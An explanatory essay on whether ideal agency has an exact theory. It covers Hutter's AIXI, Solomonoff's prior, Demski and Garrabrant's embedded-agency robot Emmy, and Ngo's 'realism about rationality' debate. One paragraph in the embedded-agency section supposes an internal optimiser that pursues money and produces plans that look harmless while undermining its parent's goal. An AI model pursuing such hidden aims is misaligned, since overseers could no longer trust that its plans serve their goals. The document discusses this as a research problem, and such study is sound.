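# Realism about rationality: can there be an exact theory of ideal agency for agents that are part of their world?

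## What is an ideal agent, and why does being part of the world make one hard to define?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An ideal agent would choose as well as any agent could, given what it has observed and with no limit on computation. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote an exact, one-line definition of such an agent, which he named AIXI. The definition assumes that the agent is outside the world it acts on, as a chess player is outside the board, but all real agents, including people, animals and computers, are part of that world. Some researchers expect that an equally exact ideal exists for agents like these, and treat AIXI as a first draft of it. Others doubt "realism about rationality", the view that rational agency has a simple, precise theory.

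### The loop, the prior and the action rule

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models an agent and its environment as interacting in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two computing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

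If the agent knew which program was running the environment, it could in principle find the best policy by calculating the results of every possible one, given finitely many actions, percepts and cycles. But it does not know the program. Unlimited computing power would be enough to solve chess, as Hutter points out, but not driving, because nobody has defined exactly what problem the driver is solving.

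AIXI deals with the unknown environment by borrowing an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over data. Take a universal computer *U*, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a string *x* is the chance that the output starts with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

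Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and 2 to the power −ℓ(*p*) is the chance that the coin flips spell it out. Every program that fits the data gets a positive weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. Predictions from this prior improve quickly. If the data come from any computable distribution, the expected total of the squared prediction errors over all time is at most a constant times the length of the shortest program for that distribution. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero.

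AIXI applies the same weights to programs *q* that take in actions and return percepts. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward and takes the action that this policy prescribes next. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, spells the rule out cycle by cycle, with a choice of the best action followed each time by an average over the percepts that might come back. An equivalent and shorter form compares whole policies π:

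$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a}\;\max_{\pi\text{ that takes }a\text{ next}}\;\sum_{q\text{ that fits the past}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(\pi,q)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *R*(π, *q*) is the reward that policy π would collect from now to the end of the agent's life if program *q* ran the environment. The sum multiplies that reward by the program's weight and adds the results for all environment programs that reproduce the percepts so far. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict those percepts. The two maxima then give the next action of the policy with the highest weighted total. Since a policy can respond differently to different percepts, the comparison accounts for what the agent will find out later.

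A toy case shows the rule at work. Suppose there are two buttons, the agent will live for two cycles, and only three programs are in the running. (The real sum has infinitely many.)

| Candidate environment | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead machine | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only left works | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| Right works better | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2 | 5 |

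Pressing left twice has a weighted value of 4 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/16 = 12/16. Pressing left and then right has a value of only 11/16. If the agent presses right first and the reward is 5, only the last candidate remains possible, and the agent presses right again for a total of 10. If the reward is 0, the last candidate is ruled out, and the agent presses left, which gives a reward of 2 if the second candidate is true. The weighted value of pressing right first is therefore 10 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/8 = 14/16. So AIXI presses right, although right gives a reward only in the least likely of the three environments, because the press also provides useful information. AIXI does this without a separate rule about when to explore. With only one cycle remaining, the information would be useless, and AIXI would press left, which would have a value of 6/16 against 5/16 for right.

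### Best in what sense?

As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent achieves higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the prior's weights. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a score for machine intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by construction. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. In the example, if only the left button works, AIXI collects 2 while an agent that always presses left collects 4.

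The weights depend on the choice of the universal computer *U*, and this choice matters more for AIXI than for pure prediction, where swapping one universal computer for another changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any computable policy, however bad, some choice of *U* puts great weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. Because it never sees what happens when it departs from the policy, it gets no evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it is the best agent only for a given *U* and nobody has found a principled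 way to choose one.

### Why the agent is uncomputable and its environments are not

No program can compute AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then one could write an environment that runs a copy of that program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives reward 1 forever after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight *w*. In this environment AIXI always matches the copy and receives only 0. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, so its expected future reward falls towards 0 and eventually below *w*. But the expected reward from deviating is at least *w*, because an environment with that weight gives reward 1 forever after a deviation. AIXI always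 takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

The same trick works against any computable agent, because some computable environment can run the agent's program and punish whatever it does. An agent that is optimal on average over all computable environments therefore has to be more powerful than all of them, as AIXI is. As a result, none of the possible worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI itself or, as Genewein and colleagues note, a second AIXI.

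Uncomputability alone need not disqualify an ideal, since an ideal is something to approximate. But Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be "limit computable", which means that some program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. AIXI as Hutter first defined it for an endless lifetime does not meet this standard, but a version that uses a modified definition of expected reward and accepts actions within a small margin of the best does.

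### Alexei and Emmy

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate substances. Here the term refers to the modelling assumption that the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. AIXI's actions depend on what it observes, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

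*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) provides the usual illustration. Demski and Garrabrant both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main center for agent foundations, the search for a mathematical understanding of agency, reasoning and goals. Their first character, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, in full detail, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant write that AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei.

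Emmy is a robot and an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she reasons about and tries to change, smaller than that world and built from the same parts. (Hutter's papers describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that AIXI and the environment are connected.) Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy's position differs from Alexei's.

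Emmy is a robot inside the world she acts on, so she has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy can't do the same, because her choice is itself part of the world and only one of her options will ever happen. If she can predict with certainty that she won't take some action, she can't calculate what to expect if she did, because the conditional probabilities would be zero divided by zero. The world may also contain a second robot with the same code and memories, and then it is unclear whether her decision controls one robot or both.

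Bayesian reasoning, the kind AIXI performs, starts from a full list of possible worlds and crosses off those that the evidence rules out. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one complete world in her head, so the true one is not on her list. This violates realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability.

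Unlike Alexei, who can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible, Emmy can reason about herself and change herself. If she rewrites her own code or builds a more capable successor, she needs some reason to trust that the result will still pursue her goals, even though we assume she is not clever enough to foresee everything it will do.

Emmy is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her parts can break or work against one another. Suppose she wants to save the world and sets one part of herself to making money for that. If that part is a capable optimiser that optimises only for money, it may produce plans that look profitable and harmless but undermine her goal of saving the world. She might create such a part by accident, since a wide enough search for good solutions can find some that are themselves optimisers.

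Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate problems. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. The world is bigger than she is, so it has room for copies of her, which is one reason her input and output channels are not clearly defined.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, find the same dualistic picture that AIXI uses throughout standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. They replace the "environment" with a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead models the environment as a universal computation that simulates the agent step by step. Emmy's situation can therefore be described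 exactly. How best to act in that situation is a further question, and Meulemans and colleagues present their own candidate as a step towards an answer.

### Three things "a crisp ideal theory" could mean

A crisp ideal theory is a precise mathematical account of the best possible agent or reasoner. AIXI is such an account for dualistic agents. People who hope for one for Emmy, or who think that hope is misplaced, can have quite different ideas of what it would be.

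AIXI is a definition of the best agent, and Hutter emphasizes that it is complete. Bayesian statistics requires the user to choose a prior, whereas AIXI leaves only the tie-breaking rule open once someone has fixed the universal Turing machine *U*, the agent's lifetime, and the sets of actions and percepts.

A theory of ideal agency could also be a criterion that many reasoners can satisfy. Such a criterion can be exact without picking out a single best reasoner, but exactness does not make it a good criterion. AIXI, for example, is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies. Requiring an agent to act optimally in the long run in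 every computable environment is too strict, because no agent can do so. A weaker criterion requires only that the agent's shortfall vanish on average over time. An agent called BayesExp meets this criterion, but AIXI does not. However, an agent can also meet it by taking an action whose bad consequences can never be undone, known as a trap, because afterwards so little is left to achieve that achieving it is easy.

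The last is a theory that predicts what real agents, such as brains or trained neural networks, will do. Hutter does not claim this for AIXI. He expects models of human intelligence to be "messy" and says only that ideal rational behaviour has a simple description. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern engine. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text may be a resource-bounded approximation of Solomonoff's method. That would connect the ideal to existing machines, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

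We can have any of these without the others. People who cite AIXI as evidence that ideals of agency exist are citing a definition of the best agent, and it covers only dualistic agents. The reply that no equation will ever predict a brain is an objection to a predictive theory, so both sides can be right. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy in the same way, but it is unclear from this which of the three would give them that understanding.

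## What does realism about rationality claim, and do its parts stand or fall together?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in a September 2018 essay. Ngo chose the name by analogy with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist about rationality expects a similar kind of truth about good reasoning. Ngo wrote that realists think intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists have an exact formula for momentum, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's evolutionary fitness. Ngo disagreed with this mindset and saw that disagreement as closely connected to skepticism about agent foundations.

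The essay lists nine ideas that the mindset makes seem natural. Ngo did not claim that realists are dogmatic about these ideas or that all nine are false. Because the essay describes a mindset rather than stating a thesis, researchers have had trouble agreeing on what the dispute is about. This is why the title of the entry on Issa Rice's wiki, *Something like realism about rationality*, includes "something like".

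### An older and narrower question

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked a related question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), which Ngo had not seen when writing the essay. They define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it was high, and joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the project coming after the breakthroughs. The opposite view is that the mind is a "swiss army knife", a collection of special tricks that evolution added one at a time.

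Salamon and her colleagues thought the evidence modestly favored McCarthy, though they called the evidence for intelligibility "extremely preliminary". Bigger brains correlate with higher intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, as we would expect if evolution could improve a brain by adding more of the same parts. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve. But people are very good at vision and navigation and poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones.

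The word "efficient" in their definition is important. With infinite computing power, a general-purpose learner like Solomonoff's fits in 100 lines of Python. But as Salamon and colleagues point out, this leaves open whether an equally general algorithm could run on a real machine and, if so, whether it would be simple.

For a similar reason, Ngo's essay doesn't count "brute force" approaches like AIXI as examples of the first idea on the list, that a simple yet powerful theory describes intelligence. Physics governs everything in a living body, but we wouldn't call it a simple and powerful description of biology. Likewise, AIXI may define the best action without explaining much about how any feasible mind finds a good one.

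### Sorting the nine ideas

One early reader of the essay suggested dividing the list into two groups. The first is about whether some ways of building a mind are better than others, and whether there is a simple reason why. The second is about whether it is useful to describe people in these terms today. Dividing the list into four shows more clearly which ideas could be true without the others. Here "the limit" means the best possible reasoning.

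| Idea | What it is about |
|---|---|
| There is an ideal decision theory | The limit |
| Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) are the foundation of a theory of knowledge | The limit |
| Evidence fixes one correct degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power | The limit |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will very probably be an "agent" | Advanced AI |
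| A simple, powerful theory describes human intelligence, intelligence in general, or both | Advanced AI and human reasoning |
| Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people | Human reasoning |
| Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even if they do no obvious harm | Human reasoning |
| Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics | Morality |
| What people would want after ideal reflection is roughly well defined, and depends little on morally arbitrary factors | Morality |

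Only the claims about the limit bear directly on whether an exact ideal exists for an embedded agent like Emmy. If the theorem about agreement turns out to be useless in human arguments, that is very little evidence about whether one exists for her.

Even the claims about the limit can be accepted separately. A decision theory specifies what to choose given some beliefs and goals, but it need not specify where the beliefs come from. So someone could accept an ideal decision theory and deny that Kolmogorov complexity has any special place in the theory of knowledge. The Solomonoff prior could also be the right ideal for prediction even if there were no ideal way to choose, since a pure predictor never has to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

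This kind of prior also doesn't fix one correct degree of belief. Suppose hypothesis A takes 10 bits to write in one programming language and its rival B takes 12, so the prior favors A by 4 to 1. In another language the lengths might be reversed, and the prior would favor B by the same ratio. Two reasoners who use these different languages will come to agree on their predictions with enough data, but until then they disagree even though both have applied the theory correctly.

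Limited computing power adds a separate difficulty. If you have ten seconds to think, one in ten seems a sensible probability to give to the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would work out the digit, so a theory of that reasoner can't explain why one in ten is the right answer for you. Someone can therefore consistently believe that there is an exact standard for unlimited reasoners and doubt that there is one for limited reasoners.

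### Will advanced AI be an agent?

The claim that AGI will be an agent is a prediction about technology, and it could be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with theory. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", in which superintelligence comes from many systems that each do a specific task, without a general agent. If Drexler is right about what people will build, there could still be an ideal decision theory, even though nobody had built the kind of agent it describes.

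The prediction could also come true if realism is false. The same essay reviews pressures that might lead developers to build agents anyway, and none of them has to involve a theory of ideal agency, just as evolution produced human agents without one.

### Aumann's theorem and the cost of contradiction

Aumann proved that two Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. A man once suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that they agree to disagree about AI and religion. Yudkowsky cited Aumann's theorem and replied that they couldn't, because two rationalists who disagree can't both be reasoning correctly.

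An old joke shows the kind of inference involved. A bartender asks three logicians whether they all want a beer. The first says "I don't know", the second says "I don't know", and the third says "Yes". Either of the first two would have said "No" if they hadn't wanted a beer, so the third can infer that they both want one. This works because the third knows exactly what each of the others would have said in each case.

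People in a real argument rarely know anything like this. Wei Dai, who has long argued for more uncertainty about several of the ideas on Ngo's list, called it "wildly implausible" that two people could share all their relevant information just by exchanging degrees of belief. To learn from your stated probability, I need to know every set of observations you might have made and what you would have concluded from each. You need to know that I know this before you can interpret my reply. One mistake ruins the process, and it is much easier to tell each other our evidence. Dai also devised updateless decision theory, an attempt to improve on the standard theories of rational choice, so these doubts are unlikely to come from a dislike of formal theories.

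The idea that contradictions are very bad is similarly harder to apply to human reasoners than to ideal ones. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have their original drink back and are three pennies poorer. An ideal agent would never have such preferences. But a person who has them can notice the pattern and refuse the next trade, and Ngo's list specifically concerns people who are good at avoiding such traps. A theory of perfect reasoning does not specify which imperfection an imperfect reasoner should fix first, or whether fixing it is worth the effort.

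### Morality, and scaling a person up

An ideal decision theory takes goals as given. AIXI maximizes whatever its reward measures, and changing the reward from cures discovered to paperclips made would not make it less rational by its own standard. So we could not infer from the existence of such a theory whether rational agents would converge on the same morality.

Either of the two moral ideas on the list could also be true without the other. Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People who reflected in this way might come to want the same things because they share a psychology, even if there were no moral truths to discover. There might also be moral truths that such reflection fails to reach.

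Ngo ends the essay's main argument with a dialogue in which a friend challenges his doubts about extrapolation. Ngo says that evolution gave us a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it is fine if some of them conflict. The friend compares this to having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17) and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thinks morality is more like taste in food, where people may want consistent tastes but can want particular foods more. The friend then argues that a contradiction like this would break Ngo's mind if we ran it on an enormously larger brain. Ngo answers that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, and that there may be "no canonical way to 'scale me up'".

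Treating people as agents with consistent beliefs and goals predicts everyday behavior quite well. Ngo asked how well this model would work for a far smarter version of the same person. It might fail only in unusual cases, as Newtonian physics does, or be as useless as a caveman's intuitions about outer space. Ngo also used a popular picture of the mind in which deliberate thought is a rider trying to steer an elephant, which represents fast intuition. If you identify with the elephant, idealizing the rider's reflections may not tell you what *you* want.

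This is a strong objection to the idea about ideal reflection, but a much weaker one to an ideal decision theory. Even if there were a perfect rule for choosing, there could be many ways to turn a particular person into something that follows it. Each would require deciding which of the person's conflicting wants count as goals and which count as errors, and the rule can't be used to decide this because it needs the goals as an input.

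### What might tie the ideas together

Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, gives a reason to think the ideas are less independent than this. Many people in the rationalist community are anti-realists about what we should do, meaning they think there are no objective facts about it. Yet many of them also work on decision theory, which seems to be about what agents should do. Garfinkel compares this to an atheist eagerly joining theological debates. Someone who rejects moral facts because they think there are no facts about what anyone should do will have trouble keeping an ideal decision theory.

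Someone who denies that there are facts about what we ought to do can still use "ideal" in a purely technical sense. It is a theorem that AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own weights, and this doesn't imply that anyone ought to want reward or use those weights. But different agents will be ideal under different criteria, and which criterion matters is again a question about what we should care about. Still, Garfinkel links the denial of ideal decision theory only to a general denial of facts about what we ought to do. A person can accept facts about how to pursue goals without accepting any about which goals to have.

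Some people hold some of the ideas without the rest. Abram Demski of MIRI, one of the two writers who introduced Emmy, is an example. "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," Demski wrote in a comment that riceissa (2020) quotes in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. ("HRAD" stands for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for much of its agent foundations research.) Demski said the same of a true decision theory and even a true notion of intelligence. Demski still did the research because Demski was confused about the phenomena we use these words to describe, and thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. In a later review of Ngo's essay, Demski said that becoming a strong anti-realist would probably make little difference to how important such research seemed.

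Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, accepts a form of realism. Filan expects there to be a theory of bounded rationality, or rationality with limited computing power, that is about as neat as the theory of electromagnetism. Electromagnetism relies on materials science for the electrical properties of each substance, so Filan's version does not require everything about a real agent to follow from a simple formula. Without the expectation of a neat theory, Filan would be less interested in AIXI, less optimistic about an ideal decision theory and more interested in experiments on neural networks. For Filan, then, the ideas support one another as evidence. But Filan's own research depends on a different belief, that real rational agents have an orderly internal structure that people can understand. Filan also claimed to be an anti-realist about "rationality realism" itself, because Filan found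 the term vague.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, called the broad mindset mostly correct but did not necessarily endorse the exact set of claims on the list. This seems the most reasonable way to treat the list. It is a good guide to what a certain group of people tended to believe in 2018, and someone who holds one of the ideas is more likely to hold the others, but refuting one does not refute the rest.

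### The 2020 redefinition

In 2020, after Demski's review, Ngo replaced the list with two hypotheses. Ngo distinguished knowing how something works from knowing its nature. People worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that an electric current in a wire is a flow of electrons. The first hypothesis, "intelligence is intelligible", is about how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will be. The second, "realism about rationality", became a claim about how well defined "perfect rationality" is, which is Ngo's term for intelligence in the limit. Ngo judges "well defined" by the best understanding we will ever have, so present confusion does not count against the claim.

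The two hypotheses are independent. There could be exact laws about what makes one reasoner better than another without there being a best reasoner, just as arithmetic gives "larger" an exact meaning although there is no largest number. A well-defined ideal could also exist even if the workings of every actual mind were messy.

Ngo compares perfect rationality to "perfect fitness". Biologists can usefully say that one organism is fitter than another, but Ngo doubts that extreme cases, such as an organism that lives forever or has arbitrarily many offspring, make sense even to someone who knows evolutionary theory. Fitness is relative to an environment, and an organism with unlimited offspring would soon fill its environment and change it beyond recognition. Ngo suspects that intelligence is similar. If so, a successful theory of intelligence might include very little about perfect rationality,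 and we would find it by studying how intelligence functions.

The new definition also changes what AIXI is evidence for. In 2018 Ngo ruled it out as an example of a simple theory of intelligence, but in 2020 cited work on AIXI as a typical attempt to study the limit. Under the new definition, AIXI supports realism, but only for agents outside their world.

At about the same time, Ngo added a note to the essay in which he took the main disagreement to be a slightly different one again. It was about how much we can learn about the AGIs we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Someone can agree that the limit is well defined and still think we can learn almost nothing about those AGIs from it.

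Demski partly agreed with the new version, including some of its skepticism about perfect rationality, but disagreed with Ngo about what agent foundations researchers had been doing. Ngo had counted logical inductors among the studies of the limit. (These are computable processes that assign probabilities to logical sentences, and no efficient betting strategy can exploit them for unlimited gain.) Demski thought their main contribution was to make rationality more bounded, and that the field was trying to dismantle the idea of perfect rationality it had inherited from Bayesian decision theory.

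Some people who accept the hypothesis of intelligibility claim very little about the limit. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that intelligence is intelligible in principle. It compares present-day AI to alchemy and says that a mature science would probably refine or replace many of today's concepts. On this view, intelligence would be just as intelligible if Turing machines, Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI all turned out to be the wrong starting point.

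### Ngo's change of mind

In the autumn of 2025, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years and was now very close to what his earlier essay had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread it to say exactly how close. He was commenting on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), which defends using mathematics and philosophy, largely without experiments, to understand agents.

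The comment says that we should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics, which reverses the position Ngo took in 2018. A reader had argued then that the people who finally explained the motion of the planets were heirs of those who had looked for simple rules. Ngo replied that planets were an unusually easy case. If sociologists were trying to find out what makes people happy, Ngo said, they could spend a long time searching for elegant equations and rely on unjustified simplifications.

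When asked to explain the change, Ngo had no full account and linked to "the closest thing I have". Ngo's research gives some idea of what changed. In 2020, in the discussion under riceissa's post, Ngo wanted work on agent design to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Ngo has since been looking for a "scale-free" theory of intelligent agency, whose principles would apply to the parts of a mind as well as to people and societies, and has described this work as mostly extending mathematical frameworks. Because the principles would be the same at every scale, Ngo thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with the technical problem of aligning AI.

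The theory might also help with one of Emmy's problems, that she can't easily calculate the value of an action she knows she won't take. Suppose an agent has to choose between five dollars and ten, and assigns one part of itself to value the five and another to value the ten. Ngo suggests that the agent will choose correctly if these parts reason about each other in the right way, and that a scale-free theory might explain what the right way is. One reader objected that such a theory would miss much of what we want to predict. We might use it to work out how far ahead a company plans, given how quickly competitors could bankrupt it, but not how millions of people manage to build a country together.

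This does not mean that Ngo now accepts all nine ideas. According to another researcher's summary of Ngo's remarks at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Ngo now thinks of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents, and regards AIXI as irrelevant to understanding agency. Ngo used to offer the weirdly modular mind of the 2018 dialogue as a reason to doubt that there was a deep theory of agency, but now seems to expect the theory to be about minds like that.

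Ngo also endorsed part of a comment by another reader, Kaarel, which described a rich field of "thinking-studies" that includes Turing's work on computation and Darwin's on evolution. Ngo would rather call it the study of intelligent agency, and would add game theory. But Kaarel also said that the field will not end in a final theory. *general intelligence is not that definite* similarly argues that hoping for a definitive understanding of problem-solving is like hoping for a grand theory of mathematics. A scale-free theory of agency sounds a lot like the kind of theory Kaarel doubts, so Ngo may not agree with that part of the comment.

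## Should a theory of agency look like physics or like biology?

Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a planet or a tennis ball. Evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's success at leaving descendants, has no such simple equation. Thick feathers, for example, help a bird in a cold place and harm it in a hot one. Ngo argued that a formula for fitness would have to describe the organism's whole body, all its genes and its environment, and that this isn't just because biologists haven't found the right equation yet. Demski went further and argued that each organism starts life near different food and dangers, so it has in effect its own environment, and strictly speaking no fitness function exists for it.

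Biologists still find fitness indispensable, so the comparison is about what kind of theory of intelligence to expect, not whether intelligence is a useful concept.

### An exact law with an awkward input

Kosoy objected that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that "descendant" is precise enough under normal conditions. Even momentum has no exact definition in general relativity unless spacetime becomes flat far from everything, which ours doesn't. "Atom" and "demand" are vaguer still, but physicists and economists build successful mathematical models with them.

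Filan's example of exact mathematics in biology was the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is a parent's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is how far its offspring differ from it on average. A bar or an E means an average over all the parents. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance.

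Take four beetles of a species that reproduces without mating, so that each offspring has one parent.

| Beetle | Length (mm) | Offspring | Average length of offspring (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 13 |

The parents average 11 mm in length and have an average of 2 offspring. Length times offspring averages 24.5, so the covariance is 24.5 − 11 × 2 = 2.5, and selection adds 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 mm. D's four offspring are on average 1 mm shorter than D, so the second term is (−4 / 4) / 2 = −0.5 mm. The equation therefore gives a rise of 0.75 mm. This matches the direct count, in which the eight offspring have a total length of 94 mm and an average of 11.75 mm.

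The equation holds for these beetles and any others because it follows from the definition of an average. But we can't use it to find out why D had four offspring. Suppose a bird arrives that eats the longest beetles first, and the numbers of offspring become 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average length now falls by 1.375 mm. The equation still holds, but to predict the new numbers of offspring we would have needed to know about the bird, the beetles' hiding places and perhaps the weather.

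Filan concluded that evolution is a fairly mathematical theory with some inputs that are hard to specify. This refutes the view that biology has no exact laws, but most of Ngo's point still holds. Ngo answered Kosoy that we could also define intelligence as expected performance on a broad set of tasks. That definition would give us a way to measure intelligence, but Ngo wanted a model of how it works or should work.

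AIXI does better than the Price equation here because its formula picks out an action instead of only describing a change. But someone has to choose the universal computer that sets the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

### Does a simple subject have a simple theory?

Kosoy also gave a positive argument for expecting a simple theory, based on Occam's razor (the principle that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence) and a pattern in the sciences. Fundamental physics has short, exact theories, and theories get messier from chemistry and biology to psychology and economics. Kosoy explained this pattern by arguing that a theory can't be simpler than a description of its subject, and these subjects take longer and longer to describe. A theory of planets in general can be simpler than a theory of the Earth, which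 has to include whatever distinguishes the Earth from other planets.

For the same reason, nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all that have ever existed on any planet. But there might well be a fairly simple theory of which shapes continents can have and which are most likely.

Kosoy puts rationality before physics in this pattern, because rationality is how we find the correct theory of physics. Its general theory should then be at least as simple as fundamental physics. But a full description of a particular mind, like one of Africa, would be very long, because it would have to cover the mind's own hardware, goals and surroundings, as well as flaws that happen not to be bad enough to stop it from working.

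Kosoy pictures the subject as a tower with the general theory of rationality as its foundation. The foundation includes the work of Solomonoff and Hutter, but also any limits on computing that do not depend on the type of computer. One example is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A limit of exactly 245*n*³ steps depends on the machine, so it belongs on a higher and messier floor, along with the agent's sensors and goals.

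Ngo found it hard to say what was wrong with this argument but offered an analogy. We can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, which is much simpler than mathematics. Likewise, reason need not be simple just because we use it to understand physics. The analogy isn't perfect, because the usual axioms of set theory fit on a page and almost all of mathematics follows from them. In that sense mathematics is a complex subject with a simple foundation, which is roughly what Kosoy expects rationality to be.

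But Ngo is right that something we need before we can learn other things need not be simple itself. Astronomers needed eyes to study stars, and an eye is much harder to describe than a star. One reader of the debate suggested that the two sides meant different things by "fundamental". In one sense rationality is fundamental because we need it to arrive at physics, and in the other physics is fundamental because rational agents are made of matter. Another reader replied that this was not the real disagreement, because rationality could be fundamental in some such sense without having a simple core.

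Kosoy's argument is better without the claim about what comes first. It then relies on the idea that "rationality in general" has a short description. But if a theory can't be simpler than the description of its subject, that only sets a minimum for the theory's complexity. The argument also needs a maximum, so that a subject with a short description is sure to have a short theory. Occam's razor can't provide that maximum, because a rule to prefer a simple theory if one fits doesn't guarantee that one will.

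With unlimited computing power, the best strategy is often easy to find. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a program that plays perfectly by trying every possible continuation and working backwards. AIXI's definition is short for the same reason. With limited computing power, the best strategy may not be easy to find, and the strongest chess programs that run in a reasonable time contain millions of numbers that no person wrote.

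So the argument gives good support to a short definition of the ideal agent outside its world, which Hutter has already written. For Emmy, the robot who is smaller than her world, it gives some support to a short general theory, if someone can say briefly what it means to do well in her position. It gives no support to the hope that such a theory would pick out the best program for her, because that program would depend on her body and surroundings, which are on the upper floors of Kosoy's tower.

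### Do algorithms get simpler as they get better?

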